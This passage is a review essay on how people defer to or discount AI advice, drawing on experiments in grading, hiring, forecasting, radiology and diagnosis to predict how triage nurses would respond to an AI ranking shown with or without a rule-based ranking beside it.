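Reviewers often start from a machine's answer instead of their own. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 online workers check greenhouse gas values that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. On each screen, workers saw a table and a value and were asked whether the value was correct. The researchers had written the values themselves to control the errors.

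Participants caught 82% of spelling errors, such as two swapped digits, and about 77% of figures that came from the wrong cell of the table. They caught 31% of errors that they could find only by understanding the rules for what makes a figure valid.

Part of the 31% probably reflects the difficulty of the task rather than deference. No group did the task without the AI's figures, so we don't know how many of these errors people would have made alone. In one hard table, the AI's figure was right, but only 21% of participants handled it correctly. Most participants wrongly rejected the figure, which is the opposite of deference.

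The participants' attitudes are better evidence of deference. Among those who had answered a survey a week earlier, people who viewed AI more favorably let more errors through and rejected fewer correct figures.

Beck and colleagues also varied whether the first three figures were all right or all wrong, and this made no difference to how people handled the other seven. Dietvorst and colleagues did find that people turn away from an algorithm after seeing it err, but their participants were shown the true result each time. The workers in Beck and colleagues' study apparently had to notice the errors themselves, and errors they missed couldn't reduce their trust.

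Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, can separate influence from agreement because their participants also made choices without AI. The 528 participants had four minutes to read five résumés and pick three candidates to interview. Two White candidates and two Black, Asian or Hispanic candidates were about equally qualified, and the fifth candidate was clearly unqualified. Without AI recommendations, participants favored White and other candidates at similar rates. When the AI recommended only one group for a high-status job, they favored that group about 90% of the time. When the AI's bias was moderate, the rates at which they favored each group did not differ significantly from the AI's.

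A low opinion of the AI only partly protected participants from its influence. Those who called its recommendations poor were still 44.6% less likely to favor White candidates for high-status jobs when it recommended only non-White candidates. However, the candidates were so similar that following the AI did not mean picking a worse one, so the harm appears only over many decisions, as discrimination. The experiment shows that an AI can almost completely determine people's choices between similar candidates, but we can infer little from it about whether people follow an AI against strong evidence.

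Triage nurses often have to choose between patients of similar urgency. A nurse who has no reason to put one level-3 patient before another may follow the AI's ranking.

*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) reports an experiment on professionals. Over 1,300 Greek teachers graded a piece of student work that came with a score of 5 out of 10 and a checklist showing which parts of the answer were right. The score was always wrong, because some teachers received work that deserved 8 and the others received work that deserved 2. The researchers attributed the score to either an AI or a human colleague, and measured how far each teacher's final grade was from the correct one.

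This gap was 22% larger under the AI label when the score was too harsh, but the label made no detectable difference when the score was too generous. The teachers seem to have taken harshness as a sign of competence, since the ability and responsibility they attributed to the AI explained over half of the effect. Yet they generally rated AI as less fair and less competent than a colleague, and most did not want to use it (Dolan, 2026, *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes*). A triage AI can also rank a patient too high or too low, and nurses may not correct both errors equally well.

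### Does answering first explain the difference?

The results so far suggest that people discount advice when they answer before seeing it, and defer to it when they see it first. In the judge-advisor experiments, people committed to an answer before they saw any advice, and then moved less than halfway toward it. In the experiments with greenhouse gas figures, résumés and student work, people started from the machine's answer and kept much of it. This explanation is plausible because a nurse who has to place the woman before seeing the AI ranking must look at her chart and form reasons, while a nurse who sees her in second place from the start only needs to decide whether anything looks wrong.

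Part of the difference comes from how researchers score the results, though. Suppose a teacher who would have given the student 8 sees the harsh score of 5 and moves 39% of the way toward it, to a final grade of about 6.8. In a judge-advisor experiment, this is a weight of 0.39, which researchers would usually call discounting. The grading experiment counts it as a failure to correct the machine, because the grade is about 1.2 points below the teacher's own. Both descriptions are accurate, since the teacher gave the advice less than half the weight but should have given it none.

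The 22% difference is also smaller on this scale. If the average gap were 1 point under the human label and 1.22 under the AI label, the weights would be 0.33 and 0.41 for teachers who would otherwise have given the correct grade. These weights are closer together than the 0.30 and 0.45 in the photograph experiment. The teachers' response to harsh grades may therefore be ordinary algorithm appreciation in a case where the advice was wrong.

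None of these experiments gave the same task in both orders, so this explanation relies on comparing different people doing different tasks. Some results also contradict it. In *Algorithm Aversion*, one group saw the model's forecasts during practice without making any of their own. They hadn't committed to an answer, but they still became less willing to use the model. The workers who caught 82% of spelling errors had also started from the machine's answer, so people don't always defer to the machine when it answers first.

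*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports the clearest exception. Participants answered 30 two-option questions about science, logic and probability. They then discussed five of the questions with an AI assistant, which argued for an option the researchers had assigned. In the first experiment, participants learned the correct answer after each discussion. For some of them, the assistant was wrong in all of the first four discussions. In the fifth, it always disagreed with their first answer, and these participants switched to its answer 61% of the time. Afterwards they rated its reliability at 2.5 out of 7.

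These people had committed to an answer and had just watched the assistant fail four times, but they mostly followed it. However, they felt least sure about the final question, with an average confidence of about 21%, and Jones and colleagues estimate that people this unsure would switch about 40% of the time by chance. The track record did matter, since people switched 95% of the time if the assistant had been right in all four opening discussions. In a second experiment without feedback, it no longer mattered. People switched 89% of the time if the assistant had always been wrong and 90% if it had always been right.

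A third experiment used a final question that participants had answered correctly and with about 95% confidence, so switching answers was always a mistake. Some participants discussed it with the assistant, and others saw only a one-line hint stating the assistant's answer. The table shows how often each group switched.

| Assistant's earlier answers | Discussion | One-line hint |
|---|---|---|
| All right, with feedback | 67% | 25% |
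| All wrong, with feedback | 21% | 6% |
| All right, no feedback | 38% | 19% |
| All wrong, no feedback | 48% | 16% |

Each figure comes from only 39 to 61 people, so small differences mean little, but the difference between a discussion and a hint is large. An AI ranking is closer to a hint because it gives the woman's place without arguing for it. When confident people saw only a hint, most kept their own answer, as we would expect from the judge-advisor experiments.

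A better account is that people defer when they have little evidence of their own to weigh against the machine's answer. Giving their own answer first helps if it makes them look for that evidence, but not if they only guess. This also explains why people gave the machine's answer more weight on uncertain questions and hard photographs, why workers missed errors when they didn't understand the rules, and why people deferred when choosing between equally qualified job candidates. It does not explain why some people turn away from a model after seeing it make a mistake, or why people can give up a correct answer they were confident in after reading an assistant's arguments.

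### Predictions for triage

None of these experiments took place in a triage queue, so what follows is inference.

Nurses are likely to depart from the AI ranking most often when they can see the problem. A nurse who looks at the man with blue lips in thirteenth place can easily correct his position. The 84-year-old woman, who has normal vital signs and a vague complaint, is harder to judge, so her final place should depend much more on where the AI put her. The AI's order should also survive almost unchanged among patients with the same ESI level. A hospital could test this by comparing how often nurses reorder level-3 patients with and without the AI ranking on the screen, and similar rates would mean the prediction is wrong.

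Feedback in an emergency department is slow and incomplete. A nurse may hear that a patient went to intensive care, but is less likely to hear about one who waited, went home and became ill the next day. How much nurses rely on the AI therefore probably depends only weakly on how accurate it is. If retraining makes the model less accurate, nurses may follow it as much as before, as the students without feedback followed an assistant that was always wrong.

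When nurses learn of an error, they will probably rely on the AI less, but not necessarily by the right amount. The participants in *Algorithm Aversion* rejected a model that still outperformed them, while the students who had seen four wrong answers in a row still followed the assistant more than half the time. A department could ignore a good AI ranking after a single memorable mistake, yet barely react to a steady run of less visible ones.

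Experience should make nurses discount the AI ranking if they assess the patient first. The security professionals discounted advice when they made their own judgment first, and *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) finds that radiologists also give AI predictions too little weight. Experience should do less to reduce deference when nurses start from the AI ranking, as the teachers started from the AI grades. Dolan reports that deference to harsh AI grades was strongest among the younger, more educated and more tech-confident teachers, so skill with computers may not reduce deference either.

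Asking nurses whether they trust AI is unlikely to identify the good reviewers. The more skeptical online workers caught more errors, but the teachers accepted harsh AI grades despite their distrust.

A nurse with fourteen people waiting has less time to gather evidence about each one, so the final order should be closer to the AI ranking on busier shifts, especially in the lower half, which the nurse may never reach. This prediction about workload has the weakest support because none of these experiments varied how many cases people had to handle.

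The effect of making disagreement take more effort is easier to predict. Beck and colleagues required some workers to type in the right figure whenever they rejected the AI's. These workers made fewer corrections and missed more errors, but they also rejected fewer correct figures, and their overall accuracy was no worse. A triage system that requires nurses to give a written reason for changing the AI's order, but not for accepting it, should likewise reduce both good and bad changes. In triage, these two reductions may not offset each other, because missing an urgent patient usually does far more harm than moving a patient up the queue unnecessarily.

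## What changes when a second, rule-based ranking is on the screen

No published experiment appears to have randomly assigned reviewers to see an AI ranking with or without a rule-based one beside it. A good test would ask triage nurses to write down their own ranking, then show them no ranking, only the AI ranking, only the rule-based one, or both. The nearest evidence comes from experiments that paired an AI with a second AI, another person's opinion or clinical trial results, so we can only infer how it applies to a nurse who sees both rankings.

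*Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026), a field experiment in college admissions, showed each reviewer scores from only one of two equally accurate models, chosen at random.

Hussain, Lam and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Physician-AI Interaction for Cancer Management*, showed people a model's output next to a fixed reference. They asked 32 physicians to choose between a "red" and a "blue" treatment for 12 invented patients with multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. The physicians first saw the results of a simulated clinical trial, which favored red for every patient. They chose a treatment for each patient, saw a model's predictions for that patient, and chose again.

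Many physicians abandoned the trial's answer when the model's prediction contradicted it. In one scenario the model predicted no survival benefit from red, and 66% of them switched to blue. In another it also predicted worse side effects from red, and 88% switched. For a third patient, 72% switched. Only 3 of the 32 physicians changed their choice again after learning that the model's training data included no similar patients.

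Hussain and colleagues see a tendency toward automation bias in these results, but following the model wasn't necessarily a mistake. The invented cases had no right answer, and a good prediction for one patient can be better evidence than a trial's average. The screen labelled the trial "Population Level" and the model "Patient Level", which may have made the model seem more relevant. No group saw the model alone, so showing the trial may still have weakened the model's influence. The experiment shows that people can still follow a model when a respected reference is on the screen.

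### Two AI forecasts at once

*Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* measured how people divide weight between two sources of advice. The 69 participants played city managers and forecast numbers, such as how many applications a grant program would get. The researchers wrote all the advice beforehand and attributed it to either an "enterprise AI" (the city's own system) or a "personal AI" (an outside assistant). The experiment produced 2,208 rounds, but each row of this table uses only 138 of them, two per person.

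| Advice shown | Weight on own first forecast | Weight on enterprise AI | Weight on personal AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enterprise AI only | 0.35 | 0.65 | – |
| Personal AI only | 0.45 | – | 0.55 |
| Both | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.28 |

Suppose a participant first forecasts 400 applications, the enterprise AI's forecast is 600 and the personal AI's is 500. With only the enterprise AI, these weights give a final forecast of 0.35 × 400 + 0.65 × 600 = 530. With both, they give 0.35 × 400 + 0.37 × 600 + 0.28 × 500 = 502.

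When the personal AI was added to the enterprise AI, the enterprise AI's weight fell by 0.28 and the participant's did not change. When the enterprise AI was added to the personal AI, the personal AI's weight fell by 0.27 and the participant's fell by 0.10. In both cases, most of the new source's weight seems to have come from the other AI. If nurses behave the same way, adding a rule-based ranking would reduce the AI's influence and leave most of the nurse's own contribution in place.

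There is too little data to rely heavily on this finding. The 95% interval for the enterprise AI's weight when shown alone runs from 0.42 to 0.79, so the participants' own weight could have been anywhere from 0.21 to 0.58. Everyone also saw the arrangements in the same order, with different tasks in each. The rounds with both AIs came after six rounds with a single source, and participants had learned the true result after each of those. That experience, or the difference in tasks, may have changed how they used advice. None of the advice in the experiment came from a set of published rules.

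In later rounds, the researchers tested how well people combine two sources by setting the enterprise AI's forecast as far from the truth as the personal AI's, but on the opposite side, so the average of the two was exactly right. Participants' final forecasts missed by 24.9 units on average, compared with 30.3 when the researchers did not adjust the enterprise AI's forecast, and the difference could be due to chance. The researchers applied the weights in the table to these rounds and attributed most of the error to participants' own first forecasts, and much less to favoring one AI over the other.

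A second source also has no influence if people never look at it. In ten rounds, participants could reveal the personal AI's forecast only by typing a code. They revealed it in 50.7% of rounds when the code had four characters. When it had ten characters and an eight-second limit, they revealed it in 19.6% of rounds, and more than half of the attempts failed. Twenty of the 69 participants never revealed it. If a hospital puts the baseline behind an extra click, some nurses will probably work from the AI ranking alone.

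### When the two sources disagree

In *Does More Advice Help?*, Lu, Wang and Yin (2024) randomized whether people saw a second opinion. In their first experiment, 428 online workers judged whether 20 film reviews were positive or negative, with help from an AI that was right on 15 of them. Three of the four groups also saw another worker's answer, which matched the AI's on about 77%, 51% or 30% of the reviews, depending on the group.

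People who saw a second opinion accepted fewer of the AI's wrong answers, but they also rejected more of its right ones, and their accuracy did not detectably change. Disagreement made them doubt the AI but did little to help them tell when it was wrong. In the study's statistical model, a typical participant with no second opinion followed the AI about 87% of the time when it was right and 79% when it was wrong. Those figures fell to about 67% and 55% when the second opinion came from a worker who usually agreed with the AI but this time did not.

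In a second experiment with 516 people, some participants believed that the second opinion came from another AI. The stated source made no detectable difference. In two of the four groups with second opinions, people were less accurate than those who saw only the AI, so adding a baseline may not by itself improve decisions. The results also suggest that the label "rules" may matter less than how often the baseline disagrees with the AI ranking, although Lu and colleagues did not test that label.

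*More Isn't Always Better* reports more favorable results. Its 348 participants predicted people's incomes, whether defendants would reoffend, or whether speed daters wanted to meet again. They saw advice from one, three or five AIs, each right on exactly 70% of cases. On income, participants with three AIs were right 73.7% of the time, versus 70.6% with one. Three AIs also helped with the dating task, but not detectably with reoffending. Five AIs were not detectably better than one on any task.

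Agreement among the AIs strongly affected whether participants changed their answers. Participants whose first answer on income differed from a single AI's switched 54% of the time. With three AIs, they switched 84% of the time if all three disagreed with them, but 44% if only two did. Participants whose first answer was right kept it 21% of the time when all three AIs were wrong, and 60% of the time when two were wrong and one agreed with them.

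Some of this is a sensible response to how many AIs agreed. The AIs were also more likely to agree on profiles that pointed clearly one way, and those profiles may have persuaded people by themselves. The evidence for social pressure is weaker, because participants who felt more pressure switched significantly more often in only one of the six combinations of task and panel size that used several standard AIs. Whatever the reason, participants found it hard to resist unanimous advice even when it was wrong.

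The experiment did not test panels of two. Two rankings that disagree leave no majority to follow, so they most resemble the 3–2 splits among five AIs. When the AIs split 3–2, seeing their advice did not detectably improve accuracy on any task. A nurse who sees the 84-year-old woman second on one list and ninth on the other may place her no more accurately than without the lists.

Reviewers could learn from experience which list to believe. *Learning to choose between advisors, algorithmic and human, over repeated interactions* reports five studies with 1,351 people. In four of the studies, participants repeatedly chose between lotteries with advice from both a person and an algorithm. They came to prefer whichever advisor favored the option that was better most of the time, even if that option was worse on average. This often overturned their initial preference for a person or an algorithm.

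One ranking might save ten minutes of waiting on nine nights out of ten, but add three hours for a patient with sepsis on the tenth. It would look better on most nights but be worse overall. Nurses who go by how often each list seems right could come to trust the wrong one. The effect depended on how easily people could tell which advisor was better most of the time. Poor feedback in an emergency department might therefore reduce the effect, but would also make it harder to learn anything useful.

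### One combined list or two separate ones

A designer could hide any disagreement by merging the two rankings, and people may then give the result more weight. One symposium talk set out to explain why people heed combined advice more than separate pieces of advice from several advisors. Another from the same symposium, *Algorithm Appreciation Rather than Aversion in Judge-Advisor-Systems* (Darrah, Cheung and colleagues), found that people gave the same advice no more weight when it was labelled as a mixture of human and algorithm advice than when it was labelled as algorithm advice alone. Both sources are short conference summaries without effect sizes, and neither describes a mixture of AI and rules.

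Greater influence helps only if the combined list is good and the reviewer doesn't need to see the disagreement. The average of second and ninth place is 5.5, so a merged list might put the woman sixth. That rank looks unremarkable, and the nurse couldn't tell from it that one method had put the woman near the top.

### False corroboration

Two lists can also produce false corroboration, where an AI that uses the same inputs as the rules seems to confirm them. Suppose a man arrives with a heart rate of 128, but someone enters it as 82. The rules then leave him at level 3, the AI gives him a low chance of needing intensive care, and both lists put him eleventh. The nurse seems to have two reasons to let him wait, but both come from the same typing error.

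When two lists agree, the confidence this justifies can depend heavily on whether they use the same evidence. Suppose a patient's chance of being urgent starts at 50%, and either list alone would justify raising it to 80%, or odds of 4 to 1. If both lists flag the patient using unrelated evidence, the odds multiply to 16 to 1, or 94%, but if they use exactly the same evidence, the chance is still 80%.

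Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, derive the correct weights for the cases in between. Their model combines a person's evidence with an AI's, but the arithmetic also works for two rankings. If two equally informative sources share a fraction λ of their evidence, the logarithm of each source's odds deserves a weight of

**1 ÷ (1 + λ)**

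If the evidence behind the two lists doesn't overlap, each list gets a weight of 1. If it overlaps completely, each gets 0.5, so together they count as one source. If half of it overlaps, each gets 0.67, and together they justify odds of about 6.3 to 1, or a probability of 86%. A nurse who treats the lists as independent will be 94% sure.

Double-counting can also make decisions worse. Suppose an AI sorts 76% of patients correctly, and a baseline that uses only a third of the AI's evidence sorts 66% correctly. Kong and colleagues' formula gives 74.8% accuracy for a reviewer who adds the baseline as if it were new evidence, slightly less than the AI alone. The loss is small here, so the false confidence is probably the greater danger, because a nurse who feels sure has less reason to check the patient.

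In the model, a more capable AI can make a person less accurate if they already have more than half of the AI's evidence, ignore the overlap and trust the AI fully, because it gives them more evidence to count twice. In that case, some distrust of the AI can protect their accuracy.

There is no direct evidence that people make this mistake with two rankings. Kong and colleagues fitted their model to 643 people who answered multiple-choice questions with help from GPT-4o or Llama-3.1-8b, both older language models. They found that people gave the AI only about a quarter of the weight it deserved, but could not estimate precisely how well people allowed for overlap. The evidence from experts is better. Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026) note in *Learning from an Unknown DGP* that the model that best fitted Agarwal and colleagues' data on radiologists was one in which the radiologists ignored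 the dependence between their own evidence and the AI's. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) analyses a person who makes the same error and takes agreement as independent confirmation, which does no harm when the evidence doesn't overlap.

More lists would not solve the problem if they shared the same weaknesses. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) simulates 14 advisers who are each right 70% of the time. All 14 are wrong together about once in 20 million cases if their errors are independent, but about once in 67 if the model's underlying scores have a correlation of 0.5.

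### What agreement and disagreement should mean

A simplified case shows how much the reviewer's response should depend on overlap. Suppose the nurse, the AI and the baseline each classify a patient as urgent or not, each is right 80% of the time, and urgent and non-urgent patients are equally common. The table gives the chance that the nurse's first answer is right after both lists appear. The likely responses are predictions based on the experiments above.

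| Case | Likely response | If all three are independent | If evidence overlaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both lists agree with the nurse | Keep the answer and stop looking | 98% | 94% if the lists share all their evidence, 80% if the nurse shares it too |
| Both lists contradict the nurse | Usually switch | 20% | 50% if the lists share all their evidence |
| AI agrees, baseline contradicts | Usually keep the answer, with less confidence | 80% | 50% if the nurse and the AI share all their evidence |
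| Baseline agrees, AI contradicts | Keep the answer more often than with the AI alone | 80% | 50% if the nurse only applied the rules |

When both lists agree with the nurse, the weight of advice is undefined and only confidence can change. Kovach and colleagues asked 377 people how likely it was that a person in a photograph was over 21, then showed them an AI's verdict. When the verdict confirmed a strongly held view, the reported probability hardly changed. A nurse who is sure that a patient can wait will probably pay little attention to two lists that rank the patient low. The greater risk is that a nurse who has barely looked at the patient will treat the agreement as a reason not to look more closely. *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* (2024) found that on an X-ray task, human judgment added substantial predictive value even where several models agreed, so looking at these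 patients can still be worthwhile.

The nurse is most likely to give the lists too much weight when both contradict her first answer. If the lists are independent, she is right to switch, because there is an 80% chance that they are correct. If the baseline repeats the AI's evidence, the two lists amount to one opinion against hers, and she should go back to the patient. People do seem to change their minds a lot in this situation. In the photograph experiment, beliefs changed most when the AI contradicted a strongly held view. In *More Isn't Always Better*, participants changed most of the first answers that unanimous AIs contradicted, on all three tasks.

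When the two lists differ, the nurse will probably give too much credit to the one that matches the nurse's own first answer, especially if it is the baseline, since ESI is part of the nurse's training. A nurse who put the woman eighth because she is at level 3 shouldn't gain confidence from seeing her ninth on a list that uses the same levels. But if the nurse put her eighth after examining her, the baseline and the examination are closer to being independent evidence.

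The percentages also assume that both lists are equally accurate. Edelson, Churpek and colleagues (2024) compared six scores for spotting hospital patients about to deteriorate in *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence*, using 362,926 patient encounters. The best was a machine-learning model with an AUROC of 0.895, meaning it ranked a patient who deteriorated above one who didn't in 89.5% of such pairs. A score without AI, the National Early Warning Score, came second with 0.831. In that setting the learned score would deserve more weight, but the simpler score is too accurate to ignore. How much the simpler score adds depends on how often the two err on the same patients, which these figures don't show.

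### A useful reference or a second anchor

One argument for showing the rule-based ranking is that it exposes odd AI rankings. If the AI ranks a patient second and the rules rank her ninth, the nurse has a reason to examine her case that the AI list alone wouldn't give. Because the rules are public, the nurse can also work out why she is ninth. The opposing view is that a second list just gives the nurse another ranking to start from, so the nurse ends up choosing between rankings instead of assessing the patient.

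The weights from the forecasting experiment show how the woman's rank could change without any extra examination. The nurse ranked her eighth. With only the AI ranking, which put her second, an AI weight of 0.65 would move her to about fourth. Adding the baseline, which put her ninth, would place her at 0.35 × 8 + 0.37 × 2 + 0.28 × 9, or about sixth. The baseline lowers the AI's weight but leaves the nurse's at 0.35, which counts against the idea that it displaces the reviewer's own judgment. But moving her from fourth to sixth makes her wait longer, which helps only if the AI was wrong about her.

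To do better than this, the nurse has to treat the disagreement as a reason to question a list, and people may not do that on their own. In *Using Advice Without Considering Its Quality*, Bregolin, Hopfensitz and Panova (2026) had 307 people guess the color of a ball from a jar of mostly green balls, with advice from computerized advisors that were each equally likely to be always right or no better than a coin flip. If seven of the ten balls are green and a single advisor answers "blue", the chance that it is the reliable kind should fall from 50% to 38%. About half of the participants did not change their opinion of the advisor at all, and people still tended to follow the advice. The known mix of colors served as a baseline, but it did little to make people doubt an advisor whose answer went against it.

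The second-anchor view is strongest where the lists agree. The two lists order 84 of the 91 pairs of patients in the nurse's waiting room the same way, so the rule-based list mostly appears to confirm the AI ranking. Both lists wrongly place the man with blue lips thirteenth of 14, so the rule-based list doesn't expose the AI's error and may make it harder to notice.

The evidence therefore favors using the baseline as a prompt to look more closely at particular patients, rather than as a second opinion on their rank. This takes time, and people in the film review experiment took longer to decide when the second opinion often disagreed with the AI. A nurse with a minute per patient has time to do this for only a few cases.

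A disagreement between the rankings matters more when the AI puts the woman, a level-3 patient, ahead of level-2 patients, because that contradicts a judgment about urgency. Putting her ahead of other level-3 patients only changes an order based on arrival times.

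## Evidence from medical triage and diagnosis

Between May 2021 and April 2023, three emergency departments in the northeastern US introduced an AI tool that recommends a triage level from 1 to 5 for each new patient. It uses what staff record on arrival, including age, vital signs and chief complaint. The nurse sees the recommended level with a short explanation, marks whether they agree, and assigns their own level. The nurses know the Emergency Severity Index (ESI) rules and can compare the recommendation with the level they would have chosen, although the screen doesn't show a rule-based list beside it.

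### AI recommendations on the ESI scale

*AI-Based Triage Decision Support* (Levin, Steinhart and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that uses the five levels of the Emergency Severity Index (ESI) but not its rules. A model first predicts each patient's risk of critical care (death in hospital or admission to intensive care), emergency surgery and hospital admission. Patients with a high enough risk of critical care or surgery are placed in level 1 or 2. For everyone else, the tool chooses between levels 3, 4 and 5 based on the chance of admission, whereas ESI would count the resources the visit will take.

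The same triage level can therefore mean different things under ESI and in the tool. A healthy 25-year-old with stomach pain who needs blood tests and a scan is at level 3 under ESI, but the tool could put him at level 4 because he will almost certainly go home. A nurse who disagrees with the tool may be applying the ESI rules correctly, even if the tool correctly predicts that he won't be admitted. The tool could also move the 84-year-old woman from ESI level 3 up to level 2 if it estimated a high enough risk that she would need intensive care.

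*Impact of Artificial Intelligence–Based Triage Decision Support on Emergency Department Care* (Taylor et al., 2025) compared visits in the 180 days before and the 180 days after each department received the tool, 174,648 in all. Among patients who turned out to need critical care, nurses put 78.8% at level 1 or 2 before the tool arrived and 83.1% afterwards. The share they ranked too low fell by about a fifth, from 21.2% to 16.9%.

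Nurses seem to have become better at telling patients apart, and not just more cautious, since they did not call more patients urgent. Levin and colleagues' figures imply that the share of all patients at levels 1 and 2 fell from 27.3% to 24.9%, while level 3 fell from 48.8% to 39.7% and levels 4 and 5 together grew from 23.9% to 35.4%.

Relias Media's *Ongoing Education, Outcomes-Focused Reviews Remain Key to Lasting Gains in Triage Accuracy* describes an analysis of more than 5 million emergency visits at 21 hospitals that use ESI. Staff had given 3.3% of patients a level that was not urgent enough and 28.9% a level that was too urgent, so there was room to move patients down. When nurses depart from the rules, they mostly assign too urgent a level, which protects the individual patient but makes everyone else wait longer.

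A before-and-after study can't show that the tool caused the improvement. The two periods at each department cover different seasons, the number of visits rose by 9.6%, and any other changes at about the same time would also contribute to the difference. Taylor and colleagues also did not test whether patients fared better after they left the emergency department.

### Why nurses who agreed with the AI did better

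Taylor and colleagues also compared nurses by how often they agreed with the tool. According to the news report *What if AI ran ER triage?* (2025), nurses who often agreed with the AI generally did better than the AI alone, and those who rarely agreed always did worse than it. A hospital could easily conclude that nurses should follow the AI more.

But the researchers could not assign nurses to agree or disagree with the AI. Each nurse decided patient by patient, and more skilled nurses tend to agree more often with an accurate tool because they are right more often themselves. If an AI is right about 80% of patients and nurses never see its answers, a nurse who is right about 90% will still agree with it on 74%, and one who is right about 70% will agree on 62%, as long as their errors are unrelated to the AI's. This is the same pattern the study found, even though the AI in this example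 influenced nobody.

Taylor and colleagues raise this possibility, suggesting that the nurses who often agreed with the tool may have had better clinical judgment and known when to follow it. Randomly hiding the recommendation for some patients would separate the two explanations, because nurses of every skill level would then work both with and without it.

Another emergency study gives less reason to think that adding a nurse's opinion improves a model's predictions. Nover and colleagues (2025), whose work Epocrates summarises, recorded nurses' predictions at triage of which patients the hospital would admit. Over 46,912 visits, the nurses were right 81.6% of the time and a model 85.4%. Combining the two did no better than the model alone. The nurses' predictions apparently deserved almost no weight once the model's were available, perhaps because both relied on the same facts.

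This applies to predicting admission, averaged over tens of thousands of patients. We can't infer much from it about the man with blue lips, because a nurse could be the only one to notice him and still not detectably improve average accuracy.

### Accuracy when the advice is wrong

Researchers have measured over-weighting directly by giving doctors wrong advice on purpose. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists rate mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI. The most experienced radiologists were right 82.3% of the time when the suggested rating was correct and 45.5% of the time when it was wrong.

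That 37-point drop is the difference between the radiologists' accuracy with correct suggestions and with wrong ones, so it includes both help and harm. If these radiologists would have been right 70% of the time on their own, correct suggestions added about 12 points and wrong ones took away about 25. Even so, they gave the wrong suggestions a great deal of weight despite their years of practice.

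A more recent experiment found that training did protect doctors from being misled by wrong AI estimates. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, Atman, Uludag and colleagues (2026) gave 20 radiology residents 15 invented breast cases. Each case came with an AI estimate of cancer risk, which was either reasonable or wrong by at least 33 percentage points. Residents in their first three years chose the right next step in 77.3% of cases when the estimate was reasonable and 45.3% when it was wrong. For residents in their last two years, who had all completed a rotation in breast imaging, the figures were 90.7% and 89.3%.

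The two experiments may have had different results because radiologists in the earlier one judged images, whereas the residents read written descriptions of what the images showed. Someone who knows what the described features mean can tell that an estimate of 20% doesn't fit them. The advanced residents noticed, and their typical confidence in the AI's estimate fell from 5 out of 5 when it was reasonable to 1 when it was wrong. Early-stage residents lowered theirs only from 4 to 3. This fits the idea that people defer when they have little evidence of their own, and suggests that experience protects doctors from accepting a wrong estimate only when it gives them that evidence.

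Training in how AI fails might also offer protection. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomized trial run in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 physicians in the trial had taken a 20-hour course that covered what language models can do and how to evaluate their output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o alongside their usual references. Half of the physicians got the model's recommendations unchanged, and the other half got recommendations into which the researchers had inserted errors for three of the six cases.

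Three doctors who didn't know which group a physician was in scored the answers on the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, and the proposed next steps. The average score was 84.9% with unchanged advice and 73.3% with advice containing the errors; after adjustment, the difference was 14 points. The physician's leading diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in one group and 76.1% in the other.

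Wrong advice probably lowered scores on the affected cases by more than the overall 14 points. If the errors had no effect on the three cases without them, scores on the other three must have fallen by about 28 points. About 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, so the loss among those who read the wrong advice was probably larger still.

Both groups had AI advice, however, so we can't tell from the trial how these physicians would have done alone. If they would have scored well below 84.9% without help, some of the 28-point gap reflects the lack of good advice rather than harm from bad advice. The trial also had no untrained group for comparison. Its results show that 20 hours of training does not make doctors immune to wrong advice, but the training may still have reduced the harm.

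### Good advice that doctors underuse

*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of research on doctors and AI, found only one randomized trial of open-ended diagnosis that compared doctors with and without an AI. In that trial, GPT-4 alone scored 92%, but doctors with access to it scored 76%. Doctors without it scored 74%, and the two-point difference between the groups could easily be due to chance.

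Doctors would have gained 18 points by copying the model's answers, 16 more than they actually gained. Some of that gap may come from advice they never received rather than advice they discounted, because they had to decide to ask the chatbot and then describe the case well enough to get its best answer.

Agarwal, Moehring, Rajpurkar and Salz had professional radiologists read chest X-rays and report how likely various abnormalities were. They varied whether the radiologists saw an AI's predictions and whether they saw the patient's clinical history. Seeing the history improved the radiologists' diagnoses, but seeing the predictions did not consistently improve them.

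To find out why, the economists compared the radiologists' answers with those of an ideal reader who combines both sources of evidence correctly. They found that radiologists gave the AI's information too little weight compared with their own, and treated the two as independent even though both came from the same X-ray.

Giving the AI's prediction too little weight and treating it as new evidence when it isn't are errors that can partly cancel out or make things worse, depending on whether the AI's prediction agrees with the radiologist's. Suppose a patient's chance of pneumonia starts at 50%, and the X-ray leads the radiologist to odds of 4 to 1, or 80%. The AI's prediction is also 80% and is based on exactly the same features, so the right answer is still 80%. A radiologist who treats the prediction as new evidence but gives it only half its weight multiplies the odds by 2 (the square root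 of 4) and reaches 8 to 1, or 89%, which is too high even though the radiologist discounted the AI.

Now suppose the AI has detected something else in the image and predicts 20%. If the two readings are independent and equally good, the radiologist's odds of 4 to 1 and the AI's odds of 1 to 4 cancel out, and the chance should return to 50%. With half weight on the AI, the odds fall only to 2 to 1, or 67%. The radiologist has therefore moved too little in response to new information from the AI, after becoming more confident when it repeated what they already knew.

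Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless radiologists can learn to avoid these errors, it is usually better to give a case to either a radiologist or the AI alone than to a radiologist assisted by the AI. That conclusion is based on an experiment in which radiologists' mistakes could not harm patients, and it depends on having a good way to decide which cases each should handle.

### How a tag in the worklist changed radiologists' work

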